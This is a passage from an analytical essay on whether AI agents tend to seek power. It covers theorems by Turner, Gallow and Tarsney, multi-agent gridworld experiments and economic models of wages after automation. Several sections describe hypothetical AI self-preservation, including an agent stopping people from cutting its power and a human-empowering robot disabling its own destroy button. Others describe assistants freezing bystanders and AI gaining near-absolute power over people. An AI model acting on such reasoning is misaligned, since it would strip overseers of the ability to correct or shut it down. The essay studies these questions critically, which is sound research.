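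I think this objection succeeds against the counting of states. A defender could reply that states are distinct if the agent can tell them apart. Being off would then be one state, and each dream would be another, which would rescue the theorem and leave Dreamland attractive. But a real Dreamland would run on computers, so an agent that wanted to stay there for ever would have a reason to stop people from cutting off the electricity, which is the behaviour Dreamland was supposed to prevent.

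Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so reshuffling those values doesn't show how it is likely to act. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make robbery look good, but this doesn't mean that Thorstad narrowly escaped becoming a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would make most rearrangements favor a crime, without making Thorstad any more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI that prefers shutdown to harming people needn't be lucky to have that preference, even if most reshufflings of its values would reverse it.

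Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this, acknowledging that some reshufflings may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Both sides therefore accept that a count of reward functions isn't a probability. They disagree about how reliably training produces the values that designers want, which the theorem doesn't address. Thorstad's comparison with a decent upbringing assumes that training an AI works about as well as raising a person, which people who worry about misalignment doubt.

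### Whether people are obstacles or options

Even if agents tend to keep their options open, they wouldn't necessarily want people out of the way. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows, and works out what she would probably choose if those desires were random.

In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, she leans towards those that leave less to chance. An act with one sure result may be very good or very bad to her, while the possible results of a less certain act tend to average out near the middle, so the sure act is more often the best and also more often the worst. Gallow also finds that in many cases Sia would rather keep her present desires than change them, and that she leans towards choices that lead to more choices later.

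Sia prefers having more choices because her favourite outcome is more likely to be among them. Suppose she can have only one prize, and must either take the one available today or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow. If she is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, she will wait nine times out of ten. This is close to Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow draws a different conclusion from it. People might threaten Sia's existence, so a world without them could leave her more choices. But agents also force decisions on one another, so a world without people might offer her fewer. Gallow thinks nobody can tell which effect would be larger without knowing much more about her situation.

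The decisions that people force on Sia may not be worth having, just as a manager who makes many decisions in meetings may still want fewer meetings. But people also offer things that Sia might want and couldn't easily get elsewhere, such as different ways of solving a problem. If these would help her achieve her goals, removing people would close some options as well as open others.

An agent that favors having more choices may not favor safety either. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If her desires are random and everything else is equal, Sia is more likely to play, because the safe option leads to no more choices.

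Gallow also argues that even an agent that would benefit from power may not pursue it. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but getting it would take too much time. Some people reply that acquiring power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants, so this reply assumes something about the AI's desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because more capable agents generally finish sooner and fail less often, and delay and failure are drawbacks for a very wide range of goals.

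An outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will choose either. If there is a small bias towards removing people, the chance that an agent does so could still be very low.

Gallow argues that power may not be zero-sum. If an agent's power is its ability to pursue its own ends without cost, then what counts as power depends on those ends. Sia's power and humanity's may then consist of quite different abilities, so there is no reason to assume that they compete.

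### Power as a set of reachable lotteries

Tarsney defends part of the idea that Gallow and Thorstad attack, without assuming that agents collect a reward at every step. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a decision tree, whose branches represent its own choices and chance events, until it reaches a final outcome. Each plan gives the agent some probability of each outcome. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery, and treats an agent's power as the set of lotteries it can reach by choosing different plans.

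With three possible outcomes, this set can be drawn as part of a triangle. Each corner represents certainty of one outcome. The midpoint of a side is an even chance of the two outcomes at its ends, and the centre is an equal chance of all three. Every lottery is a point in the triangle, and the lotteries an agent can reach form a region. If an agent can't affect anything, its region is a single point.

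Tarsney then considers an agent that maximises its expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Nobody knows anything about its goals except that it prefers some outcomes to others. Any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as one that reshuffles the same values among them. The first three propositions are about this agent's choice between a position with a smaller region and one with a larger region.

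- **The larger region contains the smaller.** The agent is more likely to choose the larger, but not certain to. Its favourite lottery may lie in both, and then it doesn't mind which it gets.
- **The smaller region lies wholly inside the larger, without touching its edge.** The agent chooses the larger with probability 1. From its favourite point in the smaller region, it can always move a little way towards an outcome it likes better. Extra money, energy or computing power might enlarge a region in every direction like this.
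- **The larger region contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller**, much as Turner's right-hand room contains a copy of the left. The agent is at least as likely to choose the larger, but it needn't be more likely to.

To see how a larger region can fail to attract the agent, take outcomes A, B and C. One path leads to a single lottery with a 1/2 chance of A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. The other leads to a choice of two lotteries. Both give C a chance of 1/6, but B has a chance of 1/2 in one and 2/3 in the other. The second path has more options, and one of them is a copy of the first path's lottery with A and B exchanged. But an agent that prefers A to B takes the first path, and an agent that prefers B to A takes the second. Since either preference is equally likely, the extra lottery makes no difference to the odds. (Tarsney shows that the larger region does win more often if the relabelled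 copy lies wholly inside it.)

These propositions support some items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can reach only one lottery. If the agent could also get that lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival never shrinks its region. Gallow's game of roulette is consistent with this because the safe option there also takes away Sia's later choices, whereas Tarsney compares being alive with being dead and keeps everything else the same. Free information also never shrinks an agent's region, since the agent can always ignore it.

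Tarsney also concludes that if an agent prefers a more powerful position, it will risk a result it dislikes to get there, as long as the chance of that result is small enough. This matters because any attempt to take power from people might fail.

But real choices usually open some options and close others. The two regions then overlap, with neither inside the other, which makes them much harder to compare. Tarsney proves that no single score for power can rank every position so that agents with unknown goals always lean towards the higher score.

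The proof uses two positions, which are easiest to follow with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get an equal chance of the other nine. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a 1/4 chance, leaving a 1/12 chance of each of the others. Suppose the agent likes nine of the outcomes equally and hates the tenth. It prefers the first position, where it can rule out the tenth and be certain of an outcome it likes, because the second gives it at most an 11/12 chance of one. If it likes only one outcome, it prefers the second position, where it can get that outcome with a chance of 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which position gives the agent more power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes it likes.

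So someone who knows nothing about an AI's goals often cannot predict which kind of power it would seek. Levinstein and Rushing reached a similar view by thinking about plans. Tarsney shows that no better definition of power would remove the difficulty.

### Absolute power

The difficulty disappears when an agent has absolute power, meaning that it can bring about any outcome with certainty. Its region is the whole triangle, which contains every other region, so no agent that maximises expected utility could do better with any other region. Most would do worse, and might therefore make large sacrifices or take large risks to get absolute power. No agent is likely ever to have absolute power, but Tarsney shows that an agent's preferences change smoothly as its region changes, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

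The theorems' predictions about AI therefore depend on how much power an AI could gain. If it had a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, most goals would give it a reason to try, unless its prospects were already very good or trying meant giving up too much. The theorems predict much less in a world with many powerful agents, where no agent can expect to gain that much power and seeking it is dangerous. An AI might also dislike seeking power, regardless of the consequences. Tarsney points out that someone who knows nothing about the AI's goals has no more reason to expect this dislike than to expect a liking for seeking power, although they couldn't rule the dislike out.

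Absolute power also bears on how power-to relates to power-over, though Tarsney does not draw this connection. The meek friends in the pizza example all have absolute power at once, but only because each would defer to the others. If absolute power has to withstand resistance, at most one agent can have it, because two people who could each settle the toppings whatever the other did would be able to produce a pizza both with and without anchovies. When one agent has this kind of power, nobody else can guarantee anything that agent wants to prevent.

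The same reasoning applies to nearly absolute power. If an AI could secure any outcome with 99% probability against all opposition, then everyone else together could guarantee no more than a 1% chance of anything the AI set out to stop. If the possible outcomes include what people do with their lives, the AI could also make people do what they wouldn't otherwise do. Power-to then includes power-over, at least as an ability, and on Pettit's view the ability is enough for domination.

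This is the closest these theorems come to linking AI's gain to humanity's loss. The link also requires that the AI's power hold up against resistance and extend to people's own affairs, and the theorems establish neither. An AI that could settle every question about the digits of pi would have absolute power over that subject but none over anyone's life. Short of absolute power, an AI could gain many abilities while people kept all of theirs.

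Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others would itself be useful for most goals. Answering that requires a model with at least two agents, in which each one's options depend on what the other does.

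## Models and simulations with several agents

Turner and colleagues modelled a single agent. Adding a second makes it possible to compare one side's gain with the other's loss, but it also makes power harder to define, because what one agent can achieve depends on what the other does. For example, a chess player who could beat a beginner with almost any opening may have no way to beat a champion.

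Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a forum post from a project that Turner mentored, handles this by holding everyone else's behaviour fixed:

POWERᵢ(σ) = average, over player i's possible goals, of the highest expected reward i could get if the others play as in σ

Here σ lists every player's strategy, a rule for what to do given the goal that player turns out to have. A player's POWER is what the player could get with the best reply to the others' strategies, which may be more than the player actually gets.

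The main result is that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. The total is exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. This follows because the players' expected rewards add up to c, and each player's POWER is at least as large as that player's expected reward. The two are equal only if the player is already making a best reply, so the total exceeds c by the expected reward that players lose by not making best replies.

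### Rivals and partners in a two-by-two game

Suppose a person and an AI charge their own batteries from a shared solar panel that yields ten units a day, and each can plug in early or late. If they choose the same time, they get five units each. Otherwise the early one gets eight and the late one gets two. Each wants only electricity, so there is one goal to average over, and any electricity one gains, the other loses.

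Now suppose they are partners who want to fill one shared battery, and both are needed to turn the panel towards the sun. They collect ten units if both come early, six if both come late, and none if they come at different times. The reward for each is the amount in the shared battery.

| What they do | Rivals: POWER of person, AI (total) | Partners: POWER of person, AI (total) |
|---|---|---|
| Both late | 8, 8 (16) | 6, 6 (12) |
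| Person late, AI early | 5, 8 (13) | 10, 6 (16) |
| Person early, AI late | 8, 5 (13) | 6, 10 (16) |
| Both early | 5, 5 (10) | 10, 10 (20) |

When both rivals are late, either could get eight units by switching to early, so each has a POWER of 8. If the AI switches, the person can get at most five, so their POWER falls to 5. The AI now gets eight units instead of five, but its POWER stays at 8 because it could already have got eight. Stavrianos writes in the comments that playing better lowers your opponents' POWER and leaves your own unchanged. Turner had expected the players' total POWER to be constant in games of pure conflict and was surprised that it wasn't.

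Between partners, the same switch by the AI raises the person's POWER from 6 to 10. If the person then comes early too, the AI's POWER also rises to 10. Stavrianos suspects that when all players have identical rewards, their total POWER equals the sum of the best each could hope for. The partners' game shows that this also requires the players to settle on the better plan, even though shared goals remove the conflict between them. "Both late" is a Nash equilibrium, because neither partner gains by coming early alone, but the total POWER there is 12 instead of 20.

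One reader of the post objected that the theorem restates something obvious, since anyone who plays a zero-sum game better leaves the others less room. Turner replied that it was worth proving the intuition, which many people already had, that when goals are unaligned, one person's gain in power must at "some point" become other people's loss. But the theorem contains no such point, because it assumes total conflict from the start. An AI that wants digits of pi and a person who wants a quiet life aren't playing a constant-sum game. Stavrianos hoped to extend the result to goals that are merely unrelated, and expected that AI systems with such goals would compete with people for POWER, but the post doesn't prove that they would.

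### Unrelated goals in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated a human and a powerful AI with unrelated goals as two agents in a 31-cell maze. The human agent first learned the best behaviour for each of many random goals. The researchers then froze that behaviour and let the AI agent learn the best response to it for random goals of its own. They chose this order because a powerful AI might learn so fast that humans seem to stand still.

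They then calculated each agent's POWER for every pair of positions in the maze. The human's POWER here measures the reward the human gets by behaving as before once the AI has adapted to that behavior, not the most the human could get.

They also varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether both could stand in the same cell. The table gives the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's across all pairs of positions. A value of −1 would mean the two always move in exactly opposite directions.

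| | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (discount rate 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (discount rate 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four values are negative, so positions that are good for the AI tend to be bad for the human, even though their goals are unrelated. An earlier run on an open grid of nine cells gave a correlation of about −0.5, which rose to zero once the two agents' goals were correlated at about 0.2.

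The ban on sharing a cell made the conflict milder when the agents were short-sighted but worse when the AI was far-sighted. Short-sighted agents both lose options when they stand side by side, so both benefit from keeping apart. A far-sighted AI can use the ban to trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and its POWER is highest where it can do this. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

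The correlation is negative even when the agents can pass through each other, which is odd because the AI then cannot block the human. The reason is that Harris and simonsdsuo attach rewards to pairs of positions, of which there are 961, so the human in this model cares as much about the AI's position as about their own.

Suppose the human can move to either of two cells, and each combination of human and AI positions has a random reward between 0 and 1. If the AI can't move, the human picks the better of two known rewards and gets 2/3 on average. If the AI can also move to either of two cells, and the human can't tell which it will choose, the human can only pick the cell with the higher average reward, and gets about 0.62 on average. The human would lose the same amount if the AI chose its cell by tossing a coin. In the maze, the human's POWER at one spot was 0.680 with the AI in a corridor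 and 0.653 with the AI at a junction, where it could move in more directions.

Much of the conflict therefore comes from assuming that people have strong preferences about everything the AI does, as the friends did about the pizza toppings. Blocking the corridor is different because it takes away the human's room to move, but it works so well partly because the human can't learn to stay out of the corridor. The correlations also compare positions within a single maze, so they can't show whether both agents would be better off in a larger one.

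### Helping one person at another's expense

People can lose power even if an AI wants nothing for itself. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest later experiments to these mazes, though they are not a replication. Each grid has 25 cells and contains a user, a bystander, an assistant, and boxes that can block the way. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goal, which reappears elsewhere once reached. The assistant learns to help only the user.

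Yang and colleagues measure "empowerment", which is how much a person's actions affect what happens next. A person with four possible actions has two bits of empowerment if each leads to a different place, and none if they all lead to the same place. They count a bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment over a run is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each level of assistant ability. In each layout, they trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table shows how often the bystander lost out.

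| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three turns | 27% | 96% |

Each row uses the same layouts for both aims, so the gap between 27% and 96% comes from the difference in aim. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to get rid of it. The other assistant assumes the bystander will move at random when it works out the user's options, so it has less reason to interfere. A more capable assistant also didn't always do more harm. One that could move any box did less damage than one that had to stand beside the boxes, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without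 getting in anyone's way.

The percentages depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box there because freeing the bystander does nothing for the user. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, but the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant. In another layout, however, the assistant stays on the bystander's goal, which leaves the bystander worse off by either standard.

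Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximises the sum of both people's empowerment, using 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals, so in such a cramped space the bystander's gain came partly from helping the user less.

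### An AI whose goal is human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, take this idea further and propose an AI whose only aim is to increase people's power. It doesn't try to find out what anyone actually wants. It calculates a score in four steps:

1. For each goal a person might have, estimate the probability that the person would reach it, allowing for mistakes, habits and the behaviour of others.
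2. Square these probabilities and add them up. This gives the effective number of goals within the person's reach.
3. Take the logarithm to base 2, which expresses the person's power in bits.
4. Combine the results for all people and all future times, giving extra weight to those with little power.

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 2. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, scores 4 × (1/2)² = 1, the same as someone with no choice.

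In the simplest version of step 4, each person contributes −1/X to the total at a given moment, where X is the person's effective number of goals. Heitzig and Potham chose this form to protect a person's last choice between two options. If two people have two options each, the total is −1/2 − 1/2 = −1. If the AI takes away one person's choice, that person alone contributes −1, so the total stays below −1 however many options the AI gives the other person.

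The protection fails when there are more people. Three people with two options each have a total of −1.5. If the AI leaves one of them with a single option and gives the other two five options each, the total rises to −1 − 1/5 − 1/5 = −1.4, so the AI would prefer this. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the general condition. With an inequality-aversion parameter ξ, which is 1 in the simple version, gains to k other people can't outweigh one person's loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect each of eight billion people against gains to all the others, ξ would have to be about 33. The AI would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power.

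Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid where a locked door separates a human from part of the space. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without being told where the human wanted to go. The human gained power, and the robot had no reason to take more than the task required. This shows that a capable agent can seek power-to, here a key, and use it to give someone else more. The result is weak evidence about other AI systems, because this robot's only goal was the human's power.

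Even this robot might end up with more power than the people it serves. If it does research and shares all its findings, some may be useful only to the robot because people can't understand them. Heitzig and Potham call this "inadvertent power seeking" and say it is debatable whether this is a problem if people also gain power. People would have more power-to but less relative influence, and their safety would depend on the robot keeping its objective.

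The robot would also have reason to deny people the power to destroy it. In a toy model with a pause button and a destroy button, it usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. It may also disable the pause button if it expects people to press it too often or rely too much on its help. An AI whose only goal is human power can therefore still resist being destroyed, as Omohundro predicted for a chess-playing robot.

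### Measures of power that miss what people want

How well designs like these work depends on how well they measure human power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment, the measure Yang and colleagues used, with the ability to reach goals. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three turns to act, and an assistant can give the person one of two control panels.

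- One panel has seven switches that do nothing the person cares about. On each turn the person can flip a switch or leave them alone, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment.
- The other panel lets the person reach any of the four goals with certainty, but allows only 13 different histories, or about 3.7 bits.

An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the useless switches, leaving the person with a great deal of influence and no way to get anything they wanted. Likewise, a bystander who loses empowerment in the experiments may not have lost anything they cared about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective by itself.

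### What produces the conflict in each model

| Model | Goals | Space or resources | Source of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stavrianos, constant-sum games | Directly opposed | Total reward is fixed | The opposed goals |
| Partners' game | Identical | Two people must act together | None, though they may settle on the worse plan |
| Harris and simonsdsuo | Unrelated, but each agent cares where the other is | 31 cells | Preferences about the other's position, and blocking when cells can't be shared |
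| Yang and colleagues | The assistant serves only the user | 25 cells with boxes | An objective that ignores the bystander, in a cramped space |
| Heitzig and Potham | The robot wants people to have power | A grid with a locked door | None in the grid, but in theory the robot may refuse to be destroyed |

In these models, the bystander could lose out often or seldom in the same grids depending on the assistant's aim, so scarce space alone doesn't determine the result. Unrelated goals don't determine it either, because an AI could pursue its own goals without reducing a person's power if it had no effect on anything that person cared about.

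The grids also leave out growth and trade, which could reduce the conflict. The number of cells is fixed, so no agent can make more room. Agents have nothing to offer each other, so a bystander stuck behind a box can't pay the assistant to move it.

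## Economic theory: what trade does for the weaker party

Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. This principle, called comparative advantage, goes back to the economist David Ricardo. A weaker party with something to sell is therefore in a better position than the bystanders in Yang and colleagues' grids.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

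| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours of work without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours of work with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster than Sylvania at making both hot dogs and buns. When they trade, Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and works fewer hours than it would have without trade.

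This works because the two countries give up different amounts of one good to make the other. Making a hot dog takes Freedonia as long as making 2.25 buns, and takes Sylvania as long as making 1.5. Both gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, and here the price is 2. The weaker country saves five hours and the stronger one saves one.

The theorem guarantees that parties who trade freely do at least as well as they would alone, but not that they will have enough to live on. If the Sylvanians needed all that food every week to survive and could work only 40 hours, they would starve even with trade, because they would still need to work 45 hours to get it. Yudkowsky adds that the arithmetic depends on the assumption that everyone's labour will continue to exist.

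The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the weaker party keeps what it owns. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that "better off" means better off than on one's own, so the theorem assumes that each party can refuse to trade and be left in peace. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, specialising would still be efficient for the two countries, but the dictator would decide how much of the cloth and wine the Portuguese got. England can grow richer by trading peacefully with Portugal, but it might grow richer still by taking the land, an option Ricardo's model doesn't include.

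### A wage that does not pay for food

Suppose a person needs ten units of energy a day to live, counting food, heat and shelter, and an AI can produce everything the person makes in a day with one unit. If we ignore the cost of the machines, nobody will pay the person more than one unit for a day's work, because the AI can supply the same output for that amount. The person's wage would therefore be at least nine units a day below subsistence.

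Trade is still "mutually beneficial". At a wage of 0.9 units, the employer saves 0.1 units, and a person who owns nothing gets 0.9 units instead of none. If employers compete for workers, the wage may rise to a full unit, which gives the person the whole gain from the trade but still isn't enough to live on.

Comparative advantage helps the person choose what to sell. If the AI needs one unit of energy to match a day of the person's bookkeeping but three to match a day of gardening, the person should garden, and can earn up to three units. In general, the wage can't exceed the energy the AI would need to replace the person in the task where replacing them takes the most energy. The person can live on wages only if this limit is at least ten units, and the theorem has no bearing on how high it is.

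Energy is a rival resource: the ten units that keep the person alive for a day can't also run the AI, which could use them to produce ten times as much as the person does. So it matters a great deal who owns the energy. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person spends 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI spends 5 joules on a hamburger and 20 on a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person gets both for the energy it would take to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

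But the AI could use the person's 10,000 joules to make 500 videos. It would trade 100 hamburgers for that energy, since it could make them with only 500 joules. People would therefore do far better by selling their energy than by working, but those who own none can sell only their labour.

Wages already fall short of people's needs in many places. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet, and that some people with cognitive disabilities in rich countries couldn't earn anything close to the minimum wage on the open market. Sufficiently capable AI would put everyone in a similar position.

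### Why horses lost their jobs

Writers on automation often compare workers with horses. *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who observed that there was always a wage at which England's working horses could have kept their jobs after the engine arrived, but that it was too low to pay for their feed.

The comparison with horses is useful against a common argument for optimism, which is that new technology lowers prices, leaving customers with more money to spend on other things and so creating work for the people it displaced. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* points out that a century ago someone could have used the same argument to show that horses would always be worth the cost of their feed. A long record of rising demand doesn't prove that demand will last, either. A paper on the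 Hoover Institution's website argues that technology increased the number of horses before it made them obsolete, and that neither Ricardian trade nor competition between superintelligent AIs would be likely to save people from the same fate.

The comparison between workers and horses has misled people before. The economist Wassily Leontief used it in 1966 to warn of what technology would do to workers. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that his warning seemed to be coming true in 1982, when unemployment in the United States passed 10% after rising from one business cycle to the next, but the long rise ended then.

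*AGI will not make labor worthless* gives three reasons why people might fare better than horses:

- Engines could fully replace horses, but AI is an imperfect substitute for people.
- People can use new technology to become more productive, and horses can't.
- People own the AIs and will spend the proceeds partly on things that other people make.

The first reason could weaken with time, because AI may become a better substitute as it improves. The second depends on how fast the technology that makes people more productive improves compared with full automation. In a toy model in the comments to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, people can keep jobs that pay above subsistence indefinitely if that technology advances fast enough. If it improves by only 1–2% a year while full automation improves by 10% or more, human labour in the model eventually becomes obsolete.

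Ownership is the clearest difference. Horses never chose to trade, and their owners decided whether they were worth feeding. A horse that owned its pasture could have kept eating after the car arrived.

### Machines that compete for scarce inputs

The energy example assumes a price for the AI's work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) work out what happens to wages in a whole economy when machines can replace workers completely. In their model, output depends on capital and on the sum of human and machine labour.

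In one economic model, each small addition of machine labour raises total output by as much as one worker produces. It also makes capital scarcer relative to labour, which moves income from existing labour to the owners of capital, who gain exactly what labour loses.

For example, suppose output is the square root of the product of capital and labour. Labour as a whole then receives half of output, and capital receives the other half.

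| | Output | Wage per worker | All human wages | Income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 100 units of capital | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| Add 300 machine workers | 200 | 0.25 | 25 | 100 |
| Also raise capital to 400 units | 400 | 0.50 | 50 | 200 |

(The rest of the income goes to whoever owns the machine workers.)

When machines are added, output doubles and human wages halve. If capital then grows in proportion to labour, human wages return to their original level, but they make up an eighth of output instead of half. Korinek and Stiglitz think this outcome would not be too bad for workers who care only about their absolute income.

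But if the other input is land, nobody can quadruple it, so the recovery in the last row never happens. Adding more machines lowers wages further, and landowners collect the gains. Workers can lose even if their wages don't fall, because richer people may outbid them for housing near the centre of a city.

Better technology could offset this fall in wages. In the example with fixed land, quadrupling the labour supply halves the wage, so technology would have to double what the same inputs produce to restore it. Barnett, who expects even misaligned AIs to do well by trading with people, doubts that technology can keep improving fast enough to offset the growth in labour.

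In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human workers in every task. In the short run, AIs may multiply much faster than other capital. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take enormous work. If so, wages would fall because many new AI workers would share the same infrastructure with humans. But AIs would also speed up construction and invention, so Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years.

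Physical limits will eventually slow technological progress. If productivity grew by only 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, land and energy become the constraint, as farmland was before the Industrial Revolution. Wages then could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and labour became scarce again. If AIs can do the same work using less energy than a human body needs, they will replace the lost workers, and wages can stay below what people need to survive.

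Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The model doesn't produce these estimates, but it does support the weaker conclusion that wages must eventually fall if labour keeps growing while some essential input and the technology for using it do not.

### Wages after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. In this model, computers can do any kind of work given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which the economy needs more and more of as it grows, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality, which it can grow without. Eventually computers do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. If all work is of this kind, total output becomes:

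Y = A × (Q + C)

Q is the economy's computing power, C is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. A worker earns A times the computing power needed to replace them in the task hardest for computers. This is the same ceiling as in the energy example, measured in computation. Work that people keep because automating it isn't worthwhile pays less than this ceiling, since otherwise firms would automate it.

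As Q grows, C stays the same, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^54 for all the computers a future economy might run. Ten billion brains would supply at most 10^28 operations per second, or one part in 10^26 of the computers' total.

Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Suppose a representative group of workers withdrew to a zone without AGI, where they worked as before and produced as much as they used to. If they had been earning less than that in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible in a competitive economy that already produces as much as it can. So their wages in the AGI economy must be at least as high as the value of what they produced before.

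The proof assumes that people can withdraw, much as Ricardo's theorem assumes that they can refuse to trade. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if production also needs other finite resources, because the workers in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. In the energy example, a person with no energy can't go back to the old way of life. Restrepo thinks such losses would be limited, since AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even without that expansion, wages and income from those resources would rise combined, but a worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

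The result also concerns the total, so some workers can lose while others gain. If computing power is plentiful and a lack of software is the only limit on automation, wages for a particular skill can drop suddenly when computers become able to do the last task that required it.

Later papers vary the assumptions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, often take far more computation than mathematics. If essential physical work takes too much computing power to automate, people keep doing it and labour keeps a positive share of income. This could last a long time, but it would be permanent only if automating the work were impossible or computing power stopped growing.

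*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines labour income in the final period before full automation. That income depends on how quickly the tasks that need people disappear, how much AI raises people's productivity in the remaining tasks, and how productive the surrounding economy is. Wages can stay up for a while if the remaining human work becomes valuable enough, but labour income disappears if the tasks run out faster than the remaining work gains value.

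People may even lose work in which they have the comparative advantage. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models jobs as sequences of steps and proves that the costs of neighbouring steps can make it cheaper to let AI do a step too, however large a person's advantage in that step. For example, a firm might leave a whole report to an AI because stopping it halfway for a person to write one paragraph would cost more than the person's work would save. This problem doesn't arise in Ricardo's model, where countries trade finished goods.

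All this concerns a world where AI can do nearly everything. Near-term effects are smaller and more mixed. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, where GDP is 32% higher by 2030, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster.

### What could keep incomes up

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist and blogger Smith (2024) argues that people could keep well-paid jobs however good AI becomes, if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. Suppose the AI in the energy example also needs an hour on a scarce computer chip to match the person's day of work, and other customers would pay 20 units for that hour. Replacing the person now costs 21 units, so the person can earn up to 21 and live comfortably. The person can keep the job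 even though the AI is better at it, because the AI's time is worth more elsewhere.

This reply is correct if its condition holds. If manufacturers make so many chips that an hour costs almost nothing, the ceiling falls back to one unit. If the scarce input is energy or land, AI owners bid up the price of food as well. Smith's other example of a suitable limit is restricting how much energy and land data centres can use. This would work by keeping AI from competing for what people need, so their livelihoods would depend on the restriction as much as on comparative advantage.

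Demand for human company might also protect wages. The interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, gives "the relational sector", work whose value depends on a person doing it, as the first candidate for what will stay scarce. Restrepo is less confident, and asks who would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI as good as the world's best were always available. Enough computing power might make up for the missing human touch. But if customers specifically want a person, no amount of computing power can replace one, and the ceiling on the wage disappears.

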